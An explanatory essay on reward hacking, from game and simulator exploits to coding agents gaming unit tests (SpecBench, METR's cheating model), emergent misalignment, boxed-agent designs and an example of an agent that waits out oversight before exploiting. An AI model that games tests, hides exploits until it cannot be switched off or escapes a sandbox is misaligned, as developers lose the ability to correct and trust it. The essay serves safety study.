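The most important condition is that the agent's actions cannot affect anything outside its domain. A Go program can only choose one of 361 points or pass, so it cannot harm people even if that would increase its reward. This condition rarely holds completely, because a computer that plays Go also uses electricity and may share a network with other machines. The remaining conditions matter when the agent does affect something outside its domain.

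A bad reward is less likely to do harm if the agent has no model of the outside world. A Go program predicts only board positions, so even if some sequence of moves would crash the tournament's computer, the program could not plan to crash it and could find the sequence only by chance. But designers cannot count on a strong agent staying ignorant of the outside world. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that such a world exists even without observing it directly.

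Short episodes that reset keep a program from making long-term investments. A game of Go lasts a few hundred moves, and then the players clear the board. A program that maximises reward only within the current game gains nothing from money or influence that would take months to acquire. If it maximised reward across all its future games, it would have a reason to weaken future opponents and to keep itself running.

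Resets also cut some strange behaviour short. In a standard test with a simulated humanoid robot, the episode ends when the torso drops below a certain height. Dharna and colleagues report that when a team looking for unusual ways of walking removed this rule, the robot immediately fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground.

The agent must also be unable to reach the code and data that produce its reward. No move in Go changes how the referee counts. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of accounts by researchers who evolve programs, describes a case where this condition failed. An evolutionary algorithm scores many candidates, keeps the best and varies them at random, so its scoring rule serves as a reward function. In one experiment, GenProg, an evolutionary algorithm that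 repairs faulty software, scored each candidate by comparing its output with the right answers, which were stored in text files. A candidate deleted the files. With nothing left to compare, the test gave a perfect score to that candidate and to all the others. The files stayed deleted after the candidate's run, so the reset had failed as well.

Two programs playing each other have no person to influence, but when people take part, influencing them can be the easiest way to win. In the strategy game Diplomacy, players form alliances and often betray them. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, told Dharna and colleagues about a game against the program Diplodocus in which the players could not talk. Diplodocus kept making moves that supported his units and served no tactical purpose. After he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus launched a crippling attack. Another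 program, Cicero, negotiated in ordinary language. It sometimes stopped replying to a player it was about to disappoint and later apologised for not having seen the message in time, and players often forgave it.

This was fair play, and its effects ended with the game. The same ability matters more when a person decides the reward. The robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball by placing itself between the ball and the camera. This worked because its judges had only one camera view. Its developers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

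The last condition is that the designers notice a failure and can change the code before the next run. Such a fix makes up for lapses in all the other conditions, as long as the failure is visible and the damage reversible.

### Agents at the edges of small worlds

Designers seldom check these conditions in a game, because they seem to hold automatically. In 1997, students in an artificial intelligence class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One student evolved a neural network that could choose squares extremely far away. Lehman and colleagues report that it soon evolved to make such a move immediately, which won many games. The opposing programs expanded their stored board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match.

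The other programs crashed because they ran out of memory. A program that stores every square needs a trillion cells if its opponent moves a million squares up and a million across, which takes a terabyte at one byte per cell. The network had no model of computer memory and no plan to attack it. Its moves landed further away than the designers of the other programs had imagined, and selection favoured them. Such moves would have been impossible on a 19-by-19 board.

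*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulator with boxes, ramps and walls. At each step after the hiders' head start, the hiders earned 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if the seekers could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. According to Dharna and colleagues, the first version had no outer boundary, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it for ever. The researchers enclosed the play area and added a penalty for leaving it.

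After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters from boxes. Another 75 million games later, the seekers used ramps to climb in, and 10 million after that, the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place at the edge of the area. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies. But by 380 million games, the seekers were climbing a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the shelter. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't on the ground, so an agent standing on a box could move it by holding on to it. The hiders found another error in the simulator, which let them force a ramp through the wall and out of the game by pushing it into a corner at the right angle.

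A tester who stopped at 300 million games would not have seen any box-riding. So a failure to find an exploit reflects how much search has been done as well as what the environment allows.

Agents in StarCraft had learned to let enemy shields recover, and they also found a way to avoid fighting. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that rewards were rising and the team thought training was going well. When the team watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the research software controlled them. Outside it, the game's own computer player took over and fought competently for them.

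Lehman and colleagues collected many other cases in which evolution found errors in a simulator:

| Task | What evolution found | Why it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a landing aircraft gently | An enormous braking force | The number was too large to store and rolled over to 0 |
| Jump | A body that knocked two of its own corners together | An error in handling collisions threw it into the air |
| Move along the ground | A tiny body that vibrated | Small bodies made the simulator use coarse time steps, so they sank into the ground and it pushed them out |
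| Walk around walls | A wiggle that climbed them | A bug in the game engine |
| Arrange carbon atoms with little energy | All the atoms in one place | The energy formula did not forbid it |

In most of these cases, the researchers corrected the simulator and carried on. The physicists in the carbon atom case corrected theirs once, got another impossible result and ended the collaboration.

### Training inside a learned world

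A simulator can also be a neural network that has learned to imitate a game. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained such a world model on a scene from the shooting game Doom where monsters throw fireballs across a room. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the model. Its reward was the number of steps it survived, up to 2,100, and they counted the task as solved if the controller averaged more than 750 steps in the real game.

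Some controllers learned to move in a way that stopped the model's monsters from shooting. If a fireball began to form, the controller's movements put the fireball out. This worked because the model was wrong about situations unlike those it had learned from. The controller could also read the model's internal state, as if a player could read the game's memory.

Ha and Schmidhuber dealt with this by making the model's predictions more random, which they controlled with a setting called temperature:

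| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controller trained at the lowest temperature had a near-perfect score in the model, the highest of any controller, but did worst in the real game. It did no better there than a controller that moved at random, which survived 210 steps. Raising the temperature adds noise to the model, which helps because a trick that depends on the model's exact response stops working reliably, while dodging fireballs still works. Too much noise makes the model so hard to survive in that the controller learns less.

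### Faults in the reward and faults in the environment

The reward in Doom was appropriate, since Ha and Schmidhuber did want the controller to survive, and so was rewarding a tic-tac-toe program for winning. The faults were in the environment. Dharna and colleagues distinguish these faults from faults in the reward, such as rewarding damage to a shield that grows back. Designers usually correct a fault in the reward by changing what they reward, whereas they correct a fault in the environment by fixing a bug or enforcing a rule that they had taken for granted.

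The line between a fault in the environment and a fault in the reward is blurred, because it depends partly on the fix. The StarCraft researchers changed the environment by stopping the built-in player from taking over. If they had instead penalised the agents for leaving the area, the same behaviour would have looked like a fault in the reward.

In a simulator, designers can choose whichever remedy is easier, but in the physical world they have no source code to correct. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment from 2002 in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an electronic circuit that produced a steady wave of 25,000 cycles per second. They had left out capacitors, the parts that normally keep time. One circuit scored almost perfectly by acting as a radio receiver. It used the metal tracks of the circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from computers in the laboratory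 instead of generating its own wave.

Bird and Layzell could have shielded the room or changed the scoring, but they could not have removed radio waves from the world. For an agent in a city, shielding is also impractical, so far more depends on the reward. The designers would have to build into the reward the many prohibitions that a game's rules enforce automatically.

### The debugging loop

When the hide-and-seek researchers enclosed the play area, they were using what Byrnes calls the usual agent debugging loop of training, watching and correcting. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he calls it a great approach for today and expects it to remain one for a while.

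He argues that it fails once an agent can foresee the correction. Suppose an agent will run for 100 days. Doing its job earns a reward of 1 a day, and an exploit that the programmers overlooked earns 5 a day. If they see the exploit, they turn the agent off at the end of that day. After 30 days, the agent could have arranged things so that they can no longer turn it off. The return it expects from each plan depends on whether its model of the world includes the programmers:

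| Plan | Programmers missing from the model | Programmers included |
|---|---|---|
| Do the job | 100 | 100 |
| Use the exploit at once | 500 | 5 |
| Do the job for 30 days, then use the exploit | 380 | 380 |

An agent whose model of the world leaves out the programmers uses the exploit on the first day, and they correct it. With the same reward function, an agent that models the programmers waits, so they see 30 days of good work and have nothing to correct.

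The waiting plan also works only if the other conditions fail, so the agent must be able to act outside its domain and 100 days must be long enough for waiting to increase its total reward. If each episode lasted 20 days and the agent's objective covered nothing afterwards, it would not have time to make itself impossible to turn off. Its best plan would be to do the job for 19 days and use the exploit on the last day, which earns 24 instead of 20. The programmers would then see the exploit and could correct it before the next episode.

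Correction can stop working even on agents that cannot yet plan. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Charles Ofria with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. To study how they cope with harmful mutations, Ofria had to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

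Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognise them and stop copying. Ofria then gave the test the same random mixture of inputs as the normal environment. The organisms evolved to perform the tasks that made them faster only sometimes, so one that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing. He finally solved the problem by tracking each line of descent and removing, while it was running, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

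Removing every failure that a test can detect leaves the undetected ones to multiply, so the organisms could deceive Ofria without intending to. He eventually succeeded because he could see the speeds rising in the main population, where the organisms couldn't hide them, and because he could rewrite the rules whenever he liked.

### Whether the warnings would come in time

A natural objection to Byrnes is that agents will not go from being incompetent to deceiving flawlessly in one step. If developers release them gradually, some will try to hide an exploit and do it badly. An agent that waited only 10 days in the example would be caught, and its programmers would learn that agents sometimes wait. David Silver and Richard Sutton, whose proposal Byrnes is criticising, want the reward to keep adapting to users' feedback, so that it can "identify and correct any misalignment" as the agent learns.

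Byrnes is willing to assume that people will notice the bad behaviour in time, but he doubts that they will be able to fix it. He thinks the patches that work in games limit what an agent can do but leave it indifferent to everything outside its reward. A wall around the play area did not make the hiders care about playing as intended. He adds that researchers have had indifferent agents to study for decades and still don't know how to write a reward function that would make one care about people.

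The decades without a solution are weaker evidence than they seem. A patch usually takes a game researcher much less work than a new theory of rewards, so most had little reason to look for a theory. A frightening failure outside a game might change that. But Byrnes is right that detecting a failure is different from knowing how to fix it. Programmers who catch an agent that waited 10 days learn to distrust its reward, but not what to replace it with. If they only remove the agents they catch, they may be left, as Ofria was, with the ones their tests miss.

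Gradual release is most useful for failures that people can survive and reverse. Cohen and colleagues similarly accept tinkering with a system whose failures are not dangerous, but say tinkering is not a solution to existential danger.

### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen and colleagues tried to design an agent that would stay on the safe side of that line however intelligent it became. They call it BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps, m, and at step j the agent maximises only what is left of the present episode:

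rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + rₘ₋₁

If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and every remaining step gives a reward of 0. In a 100-step episode, an agent that persuaded the operator to leave after 40 steps and do something for it outside would lose up to 60 in reward. By the time he did anything, all the rewards the agent was maximising would be fixed, so influence over the outside world is useless to it.

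This design lacks several of the conditions that protect people from a Go program. A person is in the room, the agent may learn a great deal about the outside world, and its answers affect that world once the operator leaves. The design instead relies on preventing the outside world from affecting the agent's reward before the episode ends.

But the agent has to believe this, and it learns its beliefs from experience. It could hypothesise that its reward is the number the operator types, or that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. Under the second, the agent might get more reward by tricking the operator into starting a process outside that later changes the memory.

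Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent start with a preference for hypotheses that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. The initial weight of a hypothesis that needs ℓ memory cells is proportional to

β^ℓ

where β is between 0 and 1. A hypothesis that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens should need fewer cells than one that follows events outside as well. If the difference is 20 cells and β is 0.5, the dangerous hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the weight of the safe one, other things being equal. If β is 0.1, it starts with 10⁻²⁰ of the weight.

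Cohen and colleagues prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that the agent will eventually use only hypotheses under which outside influence is useless. The proof assumes that the true description of the world is among the agent's hypotheses, that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that any dangerous hypothesis that predicts accurately enough needs more memory than the true one. As evidence for the last assumption, they found that successful agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments. This supports the general idea but falls far short of the comparison the proof needs.

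"Eventually" is a serious limitation, because the theorem does not say how many episodes will pass first. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn early that an open door means no more reward, long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans outside, but they admit that this argument is informal. A later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), still has only informal claims about the episodes before the guarantee takes effect.

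The design also requires a lot of computation and human time. To be sure of including the truth, the agent has to consider and simulate an enormous number of possible worlds, which no real computer could do. A human mentor chooses its actions in some early episodes, and an operator has to sit in the room unless the task is simple enough for a program to score. The agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. But the reward depends on convincing the operator, so the answers are only as reliable as his judgement. Cohen and colleagues suggest that he could use a later episode to ask for the best argument against an earlier answer.

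They also consider that the agent might blackmail the operator by threatening to cause damage outside unless he gives it a high reward. They argue that the agent can act outside only through the operator, so he could defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing.

Doing nothing would also defeat the purpose of asking the agent for help. Suppose the operator wants a cancer drug and two candidates look equally good to him, but one has a fatal side effect that he could not recognise. Both earn the same reward, so the agent has no reason to offer him the safe one.

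## Test-based rewards and language-model agents

A computer can check some answers without a human judge. It can compare the answer to a sum with the correct one, or run a program and check its output. Developers of language models now use such checks as rewards, so for these tasks they don't have to depend on an operator who may not recognise a bad answer.

### From ratings to tests

In *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict text, most of it written by people. Developers then adjust the model with reinforcement learning. The reward often came from a reward model, but Gao and colleagues showed that hard optimisation makes its scores misleading. For example, a confident tone can raise the score of an answer even when its arithmetic is wrong.

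Dharna and colleagues write that developers now teach mathematics and coding through reinforcement learning after pretraining. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) lists OpenAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic among the companies that have trained leading models this way on tasks such as programming problems.

For programming, the check is usually a set of *unit tests*. Each one runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected output. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) uses a typical reward of this kind, in which models earned 4 for passing the tests and 1 for setting out their reasoning in the required format.

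If the task is to write a function that sorts any list of numbers, but the tests try only two lists, a function that recognises those two and returns stored answers earns the full reward, although it cannot sort anything else. Like a game score, the reward is exact and takes little compute to calculate, but it measures only part of what the designers want.

An Atari agent can only make joystick moves. It starts by making them at random and has to find an exploit by trial and error. A language model has already been trained on text about programming, testing and ways of cheating on tests, and developers may also let it run commands, edit files and use the internet.

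### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far passing tests can overstate the quality of a program. Its 30 tasks range from writing a program that reads a common data format to writing the core of an operating system. The reference solutions range from 1,500 to 110,000 lines of code.

The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. The researchers keep back hidden tests that combine features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test requires both in one query. The specification already demands such combinations, and the reference solution passes both sets. The *reward hacking gap* is

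Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The benchmark does not train the models. The optimisation pressure comes from an outer program that makes the agent revise its code again and again. The outer program used one of three search methods, two of which favour the version with the best visible score. Every model came close to a perfect visible score, but the hidden scores varied widely:

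| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler that looks up stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Genuine C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Database with separate code for each feature | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| C compiler written under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can run. In the first case, the agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" recognised each test program and returned the stored result. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler, but the search method, AIDE, chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. (Some of the SpecBench researchers had developed AIDE themselves.)

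The supervised compiler failed in a less obvious way. Its developer had tested it on more than 900 valid programs, which it handled well. But none of the tests checked whether it rejected invalid programs, and it accepted invalid ones, such as a program that gives three numbers to a function that takes two.

Deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. More often, the code for each feature worked on its own but could not pass information to the rest of the program. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, which is debatable, because an agent can pass easy tests and fail harder ones without having exploited the easy ones.

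One of their experiments helps separate the two explanations. When they added tests of combined features to the visible set, the database's gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could do the work once the reward covered it. The C compiler's gap grew by 25 points, and the gap hardly changed on several other tasks, which suggests that the work was too hard for the agents. A small gap doesn't always mean that a program works, since a program that fails every test also has a gap of 0.

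The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code. However, size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and larger programs also had fewer tests per line. On average, the short tasks had one visible test for every 96 lines of the reference solution, while the long tasks had one for every 844.

Stronger models had smaller gaps, presumably because a model that can build a working database relies less on shortcuts. But more searching did not reliably narrow the gap, and in several settings widened it.

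Search had a clearer effect in an earlier version of the project. Agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors, and their visible score was each program's speed when run alone. The researchers also checked whether the program sped up the training of a whole neural network. The gap between the success rates on these two tests grew from 26.4 percentage points at the 10th step of the search to 57.8 at the 100th.

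### Measuring a model that cheats

Reward hacking also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time.

METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends on what one does with such attempts:

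| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A model's measured time horizon can depend heavily on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take people 20 hours. It solves three honestly, passes three by cheating and fails four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if those three attempts are excluded, and 60% if cheating counts as success. Only the last figure puts its time horizon above 20 hours. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's set take 16 hours or more, so a few exploits on long tasks can change the result greatly.

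METR usually counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this method puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. But the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly, so this estimate of 11.3 hours may be too low. If exploits count as successes, the estimate reflects the model's skill at finding bugs as well as at writing software. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, relying partly on other benchmark results that OpenAI had supplied.

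METR found the cheating partly reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported similar behaviour, which suggests that it would also notice something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. Ofria's digital organisms had avoided detection in a similar way when they stopped copying themselves during his tests.

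### What still limits a coding agent

A coding agent lacks much of the isolation that made a Go program harmless. Pretraining gives it a detailed but imperfect model of the outside world, and the code and data that decide its reward may be on the same computer as the files it is editing. Developers try to confine its actions to a sandbox, a restricted part of a computer system, but this is much less secure than limiting a program to moves on a Go board. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating reached real outside systems, and METR concluded in August that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked.

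Coding agents can write more code than a developer can read, so, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the developer comes to rely on the test results. An agent that passes the tests by exploiting them therefore also misleads the developer, who would otherwise have caught the exploit.

Two of the old protections partly remain. Most coding tasks still end within hours or days, which limits what an agent can gain from a slow plan, and developers can still find a failure and retrain the model. Language models also often write out their reasoning before they act, which gives developers an advantage that Atari researchers lacked. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train models on the content of this reasoning, because penalising bad intentions could teach a model to stop writing them down.

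### Common sense in the reward

A designer could use a language model's common sense, rather than a narrow test, to decide what to reward. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) tried this with the game NetHack. They showed Llama 2 pairs of short messages from the game, such as "The door opens", and asked which message in each pair described the better event. They then trained a reward model on its choices and used that model to train an agent.

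An agent trained only on the language model's preferences earned a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. It also lived longer and gained more experience, while the score-trained agent rushed into dangerous parts of the dungeon.

The researchers then gave the agent a specific goal, to find a character called the Oracle deep in the dungeon. The environment gave a reward of 50 when its software detected the Oracle next to the agent. The full reward was

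r = α₁ × (reward from the language model's preferences) + α₂ × (reward for finding the Oracle)

where α₁ and α₂ are weights. The agent succeeded in about 30% of games, although earlier methods had made no real progress without human demonstrations. But it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mould, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mould, ate it and began to hallucinate, which made other monsters change their appearance. The agent then stayed near a monster without attacking until the monster looked like the Oracle, and the software counted the task as complete.

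The hallucination falsely triggered the environment's check for the Oracle, not the reward based on Llama 2's preferences. But the preference-based reward had helped the agent learn to survive long enough to reach the exploit, which an agent trained only to find the Oracle never discovered. Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, because combining two rewards that each seemed acceptable produced bad behaviour.

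The result also depended on how the instructions to Llama 2 were worded. When the researchers reworded them without much changing their meaning, the agent went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. In another version, success counted only if the agent was not hallucinating. The game was closed enough for this one extra rule to remove the exploit, and the agent still performed well, though it succeeded less often.

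Agents that are themselves pretrained can also exploit flaws in a reward function. Dharna and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent that learned Minecraft from videos of people playing and then practised with rewards for obtaining items. It found a glitch that made an item appear in its inventory without being crafted. The reward function counted the item, although the agent could not use it. An agent pretrained specifically on the opening minutes of human games did not exploit the glitch, perhaps because it had a stronger habit of crafting the basic tools properly.

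### When reward hacking spreads

The CoastRunners agent that learned to circle in a lagoon became worse at racing, but it learned nothing about honesty. A language model is trained on text that includes people's views of cheating, so training it to cheat on coding tasks may also change its behaviour outside coding.

Anthropic studied the effects of reward hacking in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025). According to Golechha and colleagues, the researchers told a model about possible exploits, either in its instructions or through additional training documents, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic used for its own models. The models that learned to exploit the tests also misbehaved in evaluations unrelated to those tasks. Researchers call this spread *emergent misalignment*.

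OpenAI had found something similar on a smaller scale. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that a version of OpenAI's o3-mini model that learned to hack unit tests became more deceptive about its use of tools as training went on, while a comparison model became less deceptive.

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's experiment with four openly available models. When they described the exploits in the instructions but asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to use them under most training settings. The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. One of the worst models misbehaved in 12.8% of cases on average across six evaluations, but most of that came from one evaluation, Frame Colleague, where the rate was 65%. Its average on the other five was about 2.4%.

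Some of the change also came from the training documents rather than the reward. Two of the four models became more misaligned after training on documents about the exploits, before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had not seen this in its own model. The evidence therefore supports the claim that reward hacking can spread, but not that it usually does.

Whether reward hacking leads to misalignment seems to depend on how the model understands the exploit. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that misalignment rose clearly when models began to hack, and did not rise in runs where they never learned to. But when the instructions during training presented hacking as acceptable, models that hacked scored about as well on alignment as models that never had. Hacking was rewarded with or without those instructions, so the reward alone cannot explain the difference. Using documents to teach a model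 that hacking was acceptable did not give the same protection, even though the model expressed that belief when questioned.

### How much good behaviour comes from pretraining

Most language models do not exploit every test they could. A test-based reward gives an honest solution and an undetected exploit the same score, so any preference for the honest solution must come from something other than that reward.

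The KL penalty that developers use to keep a model close to its starting point makes this easy to calculate. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to

(its probability before training) × e^(reward/β)

Suppose passing the tests earns 1, failing earns 0 and β is 0.1. Before training, the model tries an exploit that works once in 1,000 attempts, whether the problem is easy or hard:

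| Outcome | Easy problem, before | Easy problem, after | Hard problem, before | Hard problem, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 50% | 99.8% | 0.01% | 8.7% |
| Exploit | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 87.3% |
| Failure | 49.9% | Under 0.01% | 99.89% | 4.0% |

Training multiplies the odds of an honest solution and of an exploit, each relative to a failure, by about 22,000. The ratio of honest solutions to exploits therefore stays as it was before training, at 500 to 1 on the easy problem and 1 to 10 on the hard one. A developer who tested the trained model on easy problems would see almost no exploits and might conclude that the reward was sound.

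By the same calculation, exploits can make up a smaller share of a stronger model's successes, because it finds more genuine solutions. But developers also give stronger models harder problems, and a model that knows more about software may find more exploits.

The starting point differs between models and includes pretraining and other training, such as learning to follow instructions. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that, after similar training on exploits, Qwen models used unfamiliar exploits more often only when asked to hack, while GPT-OSS models used them more often even when not asked.

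In practice, the starting point does not protect a model for long if the tests are easy to exploit. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. The calculation also treats each problem separately, whereas training changes one network that handles them all, so a habit learned on hard problems can carry over to easy ones. A small amount of cheating in the training data may be enough to start such a habit. In another study they cite, severe reward hacking followed when 1% of the examples a model imitated before reinforcement learning contained cheating.

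## Proposed rewards for agents that learn in the real world

Language models learn many of their habits from human text, and those habits limit what they do under a bad reward. Some prominent researchers want agents that rely much less on human text, because they think it also limits what an agent can discover. These agents would learn mainly from the results of their own actions, as AlphaZero did, but in the real world instead of in board games. Their behaviour would then depend far more on the reward function.

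### Rewards from measurements

The best-known proposal is in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Richard Sutton. They object to rewards in which a person judges an action before anyone has seen its results. A rater who does not understand a new idea gives it a low score, so the agent cannot get far beyond what its raters already know.

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton prefer *grounded rewards*, which measure the results of an agent's actions. If an agent wrote a cake recipe, for example, somebody would bake the cake, eat it and report how it tasted, instead of an expert rating the recipe on paper. Rewards could also come from exam results, profits, energy use or carbon dioxide levels.

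Their main example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. However, formal proof is almost as closed a domain as Go.

Silver and Sutton accept that a single measurement would make a poor goal for a general assistant. They suggest a neural network that takes the agent's interactions with its user and environment as input and outputs a single number as the reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. If she asks to learn Spanish, it might return her exam results. Her feedback, such as how satisfied she is, is used to retrain the network to choose and combine measurements better, so a little feedback could guide a lot of learning.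 Silver and Sutton call this *bi-level optimisation*, with user feedback as the top-level goal and measured signals as the lower-level one.

The agents would learn over months or years without a reset, act on their own, and plan with a world model that predicts consequences, including rewards. A Go program was harmless largely because it did none of these things outside its game. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people would have fewer chances to intervene and that the agents might be harder to interpret. They also expect some safety benefits. An agent could notice that it was upsetting people and change its behaviour, trial and error could gradually correct a bad reward, and the slowness of physical experiments might limit how fast an AI could improve itself. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

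### What Silver and Sutton did next

Both men have since founded companies. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that three of the six cofounders worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program. Silver wants to move from games to the real world by putting agents in simulations, where they would learn to achieve goals and work together. He has been guarded about what the simulations will look like, according to *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*.

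Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed, and seems to be taking a different approach. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises their "big world hypothesis" that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, and that an agent therefore has to keep learning for as long as it acts.

Training in a simulator is safer in that researchers can reset the world and patch an exploit, as they did in hide-and-seek. However, an agent that has learned from simulated heart rates may do something unexpected with a real tracker. Sutton's agents would keep receiving corrections from the real world, but they would also make their mistakes there.

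The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way* explains that OaK, Sutton's design for such an agent, assumes that any goal amounts to maximising a single number. Somebody still has to choose that number. The assumption also needs qualifying if the number can depend only on the present state, as Abel and colleagues showed with the robot that could go round the grid in either direction.

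### LeCun's fixed costs

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of machine learning, proposed a different arrangement in his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. His agent minimises a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. The cost of a state s has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

The *intrinsic cost*, IC, is a weighted sum of drives that the designers build in and that neither learning nor the agent can alter. LeCun's suggestions include avoiding pain, keeping a full energy supply, seeking new situations and perceiving joy in nearby people. The *trainable critic*, TC, learns to predict future intrinsic costs. If touching a hot stove has a cost of 10, the critic learns to predict a high cost when the robot's hand is moving towards the stove. The agent uses a world model to predict the results of its possible actions and picks the sequence with the lowest total cost.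 Another module, the configurator, can change the weights to suit the task.

An agent can't rewrite its own reward if its intrinsic cost really is unchangeable, but that cost may still be badly chosen. Suppose the robot measures joy as the share of nearby faces that are smiling. If six of the ten people in a room are smiling, it could get a perfect score by cheering up the other four or by making them leave. Even if the intrinsic cost is well chosen, the critic can make mistakes, because it has to estimate the cost of plans unlike anything the robot has tried.

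LeCun has since put more weight on *guardrails*, built-in conditions that every plan must satisfy. In August 2025, he named empathy and submission to humans as important ones, along with simpler rules such as not running people over. A strict condition has an advantage over a penalty because no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. But the agent can obey it only as far as its world model predicts violations and its sensors detect them, and no one has yet shown how to write "empathy" as such a condition. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop agents that plan with learned world models.

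### A fitness assistant with more and more options

Byrnes, who had earlier written a similar critique of LeCun, replied to Silver and Sutton in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He asks what an agent would do if it were extremely good at raising their example rewards. For the fitness assistant, suppose the network returns this reward each day:

r = steps/10,000 + hours of sleep/8 + (80 − resting heart rate)/20

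It looks sensible. A user who takes 4,000 steps, sleeps for 6 hours and has a resting heart rate of 76 starts at 0.4 + 0.75 + 0.2 = 1.35. The table gives invented but plausible results for an assistant that gains more ways to act:

| What the assistant can do | Best use of it | Steps | Sleep | Heart rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give advice | Suggest walking to work and an earlier bedtime | 8,000 | 8 h | 70 | 2.3 |
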